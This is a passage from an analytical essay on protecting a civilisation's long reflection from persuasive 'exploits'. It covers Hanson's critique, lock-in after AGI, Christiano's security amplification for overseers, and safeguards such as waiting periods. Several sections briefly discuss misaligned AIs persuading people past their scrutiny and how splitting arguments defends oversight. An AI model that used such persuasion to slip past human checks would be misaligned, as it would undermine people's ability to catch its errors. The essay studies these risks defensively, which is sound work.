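Years may also be a poor measure of how much reflection takes place. Forethought expects that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. If this made *a* and *b* a hundred times larger, the society would still spend 4.8% of its time captured but would reach that level sooner. But recovery may depend partly on slow events, such as a new generation growing up with different ideas. If *a* rose a hundredfold and *b* did not change, the society would spend 83% of its time captured.

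### Keeping a reflection open to correction

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that people need only be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming for before each step that could fix much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. They need not solve ethics first, and other changes could go ahead in the meantime. Ord also worries that a world government with a single point of control could lock in bad values, and would prefer the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

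MacAskill puts more weight on keeping options open. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, explains that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. Forethought's conditions for a viatopia include keeping a wide variety of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and maintaining enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

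Stability protects the arrangements from a captured majority, but it can also stop people from repairing them. If a constitution contains a moral mistake, a rule that makes amendment very hard will keep the mistake in force after most people have recognised it.

*Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's idea of a global constitutional convention that its members could repeatedly extend as they found more questions to consider. They could keep postponing the decision, so they would not have to decide everything at the start or know in advance how long they needed.

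Some critics think humanity could not reach this stage with its options still open. According to the EA Forum's article, they argue that removing nearly all existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to inform. If the critics are right, an exploit could do the most damage before the reflection begins, while people are frightened and in a hurry.

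### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that preventing irreversible change during a long reflection would take far more power than the idea's supporters realise. Most such change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. For example, cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should, as millions of people bought cars and builders put houses further apart, and undoing this would now be enormously expensive. Changes like this can build up within a few decades. Stopping them for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war does, and Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

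Such a government would also change what people want. They would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and it might go on forever. Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

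In the model's terms, Hanson describes a society whose *b* has fallen to zero for the belief that the reflection should continue. Habit and a voting rule would be enough to cause this, without any exploit.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also objects to MacAskill's wish for a central power that could limit competition between values. Competition may be one way people find out they are wrong. A reader's comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that people may have learned to deliberate well only because of competition. On this account, the Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely by conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid being conquered. A reader of Hanson's post fears that during a long reflection the ideas that spread best, like parasites, would take over.

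Supporters can reply that Ord's version needs less control than Hanson assumes. An authority that forbade only a few visible acts, such as launching spacecraft to settle other stars, could let life on Earth change as usual. This seems right, but it offers less protection, because ordinary change could still lead people to values they would not have chosen, and it could become too hard to reverse.

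A second reply is that competition weeds out beliefs that make a society poor or easy to conquer, but not all bad beliefs do that. A society that enslaves its neighbours may do very well. Forethought considers it a danger that evolutionary forces, rather than deliberation, could determine the long-term future. Competition would soon correct an exploit that persuaded people to stop growing food, but not one that persuaded them to fill distant galaxies with something worthless, at least until the work had used up a great deal of their resources.

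A simpler answer to Hanson's worry about a veto is a constitution that makes the authority expire every 50 years unless a majority votes to renew it. No small group could then keep the authority going, but a captured majority could end the reflection by letting it lapse. A society has to choose which of these outcomes to make harder. Hanson's case is strong against any plan to halt all practically irreversible change, but much weaker against a plan that only forbids a short list of acts.

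### Lock-in after advanced AI

Societies have often abandoned moral mistakes because the people who held them died and their children thought differently. Advanced technology could remove this source of correction. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, which summarises MacAskill's recent work, points out that people might live forever or pass their values perfectly to the next generation. They might also alter their own minds. For example, religious zealots could make themselves unshakeably certain, and *b* would then be zero for them, whatever arguments came later.

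Institutions could become just as permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and build institutions that pursue it for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Hanson doubts that anything would last forever, because any power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. If recovery depended on that competition, it would take about that long.

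The same technology could preserve a rule that keeps questions open. An AI institution might guarantee that critics can always publish, or refuse to carry out an irreversible project until people have debated it for a century. Making conclusions permanent is dangerous, but it may be useful to make the means of correcting them permanent. Someone would have to write the rule correctly the first time, though, which would be difficult.

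Much of this could happen before a long reflection starts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in without an existential catastrophe. By the time people began to reflect, earlier generations might already have settled many of the questions.

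AI could also make recovery faster. Forethought expects AI advisers to help people find factual mistakes and reasoning errors that they would recognise once someone pointed them out. This should raise *b* for exploits that depend on such errors. But people may not ask for that kind of help. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a policy rather than whether their values are wrong. Someone who told an AI adviser to reason only within a particular religion or ideology would get very sophisticated help in staying within it.

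### Splitting an argument into small pieces

Another approach is to have people judge an argument without any one of them seeing all of it. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original proposal for AI debate, calls this *security amplification*. *Universality and security amplification* describes a hypothetical group of many copies of one cooperative person working together. If each copy goes wrong at random on one day in a million, the others can catch it. But if a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it would also persuade any other copy that was shown it.

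Christiano uses *attack* to mean any sequence of messages that stops someone from cooperating, so a sufficiently harmful exploit would be an attack. He hopes that attacks need a certain amount of complexity. If the group can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, each person will see only safe pieces. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on one person. Groups built out of such groups might be even harder to attack.

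Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to be drawn at random. Half of the draws are made by picking a random larger question and taking one of its parts. "When did this happen?" is therefore simple, because it could be part of thousands of larger questions, such as whether an event helped cause the Great Depression. If people split a question into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the original as long as no one who saw only that part could have more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

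People could partly test whether the simple questions are safe. Christiano calculates that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million a year. If they deliberately looked for dangerous questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by drawing at random. Christiano would feel fairly safe if people saw only questions simple enough to turn up within about 10⁸ (100 million) random draws, and quite unsafe at 10³⁰. The 10⁸ limit is very tight, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows that many two-word phrases, although ordinary English is predictable enough for somewhat longer messages to fit.

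For a moral argument, this might mean asking a reader whether one claim follows from two others without revealing the conclusion they support. Liking the conclusion could not then make the reader judge a step more leniently. The argument's wide scope and the suggestion that only brave people accept it would also have no effect, because the reader would never see the whole argument.

The main objection is that some judgements require seeing the whole problem. Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, who asked how such a group would translate from French. A good translator knows far more than she can explain, and she uses that knowledge by reading entire sentences. If nobody may see an entire sentence, the translation gets worse. If the task is split finely enough, the group may know no French and have to recommend a dictionary instead of translating.

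Moral judgement could be similar. Someone may see that a described life would be lonely and pointless, but only after reading the whole description. Splitting an argument among readers also doesn't reveal what it omits. If the argument never mentions consent, a thousand readers could each approve their own piece because none of them can tell that consent is missing from the whole.

Christiano accepts that the group would lose abilities, and describes its members as "impoverished" overseers who could answer only the billion most common questions. They might compensate by learning to use outside experts, but this brings back some of the risk, since an exploit might have persuaded those experts. It is an open question whether enough people with such narrow views could together reason about anything at all, or would get stuck.

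A group of safe members could still be unsafe, because ideas that spread well from member to member could come to dominate it. Even a harmless-looking division of labour can go wrong. If one person works out what someone values and another works out which action those values favour most, the group may end up pursuing a slightly mistaken account of the values and resisting correction. Security amplification might therefore greatly lower *a* for exploits that depend on a long build-up, while also lowering *b* for mistakes that people can see only by looking at the whole.

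### Comparing five arrangements

With the earlier figures, halving *a* and doubling *b* each reduce the long-run share of time spent captured from 4.8% to 2.4%. But for exploits that nobody recovers from, *b* is zero and doubling it has no effect, so keeping *a* low matters more in a very long reflection.

| Arrangement | Chance of capture (*a*) | Chance of recovery (*b*) | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
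| Waiting periods | Unchanged | Unchanged, but people have longer to recover before acting | A captured majority abolishes the wait |
| Groups that don't share arguments at first | Lower for the society as a whole | Higher while some groups stay free | Groups drift too far apart to correct one another |
| A protected minority that keeps the old view | About the same | Higher | Old mistakes survive |
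| AI assistants that check arguments | Lower if they catch what people miss | Higher if people keep checking too | People stop checking |
| Limits on optimising arguments | Lower | Lower if the authority suppresses criticism | Secret optimisation and censorship |

Suppose a society carries out an irreversible decision only if a majority has supported it for 100 consecutive years. If *b* is 0.02, only 13% of captures would last that long. If *b* is 0.001, about 90% would, so waiting is of little use unless people spend the time looking for mistakes. A captured majority might also abolish the rule, perhaps because it feared that a rival would act first. Applying the 100-year wait to the rule's own repeal would make it harder to remove, but would also prevent the society from acting quickly in a real emergency.

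Keeping groups separate slows the spread of an exploit. If ten groups exchange no arguments for their first century, an argument that would have persuaded all of them may persuade only one, and the other nine can examine it later without having already accepted it. Separation also slows the spread of good arguments. When the groups meet, each will probably present whatever its own members found most convincing, so the exchange could select the most powerful exploit that any of them had found.

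Groups that reflected separately for centuries might also no longer agree on what counts as a mistake, and would then be unable to correct one another. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. After 10 metres, two people are still close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction puts them far apart. Comparing notes every few decades would reduce this danger but would give exploits more opportunities to spread.

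A protected minority would help a society recover from capture. Once everyone has accepted a new view, people know the old one mainly from its opponents' descriptions, which may leave out its best arguments. A community with the money and legal right to go on teaching the old view could present those arguments properly when doubts arose. But protecting minorities in this way would preserve good and bad views equally. After the abolition of slavery, it would have paid for schools that defended slavery. Giving the minority a right to be heard seems much safer than giving it a veto.

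AI assistants could examine far more arguments than people can, and Forethought has published work on AI tools for "collective epistemics", or how groups form beliefs. If many people used similar assistants, they would share a blind spot, but too much trust is a problem even for someone whose assistant is different. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI persuader would be unlike a salesman because it will usually be in people's interest to believe what it says. The danger is that they won't notice the few occasions when something is off. A person whose assistant has been right about 10,000 arguments has little reason to spend a week checking the next one. Regularly testing people with arguments that contain planted mistakes might keep them alert, but only to the kinds of mistake the testers know how to plant.

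Limits on optimisation would restrict the search for exploits. In the earlier example of an editor who publishes the most convincing argument, exploits dominated only when the search was very large. A society could cap the number of versions that anyone may test on an audience, or require authors to disclose how many they tested. Either rule would have to cover AI systems as well as human authors.

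Such a limit would be hard to set, because a philosopher who rewrites an essay 30 times after showing it to friends is also optimising it, and may make it clearer and sounder. Anyone who secretly broke the rule would have an unusual advantage, because audiences that rarely met optimised arguments would have little practice in resisting them. Enforcing the rule would require an authority that could inspect how people developed their arguments, including their private conversations with AI systems. If that authority were persuaded by an exploitative argument, it could use the same powers to suppress criticism that might have exposed the exploit.
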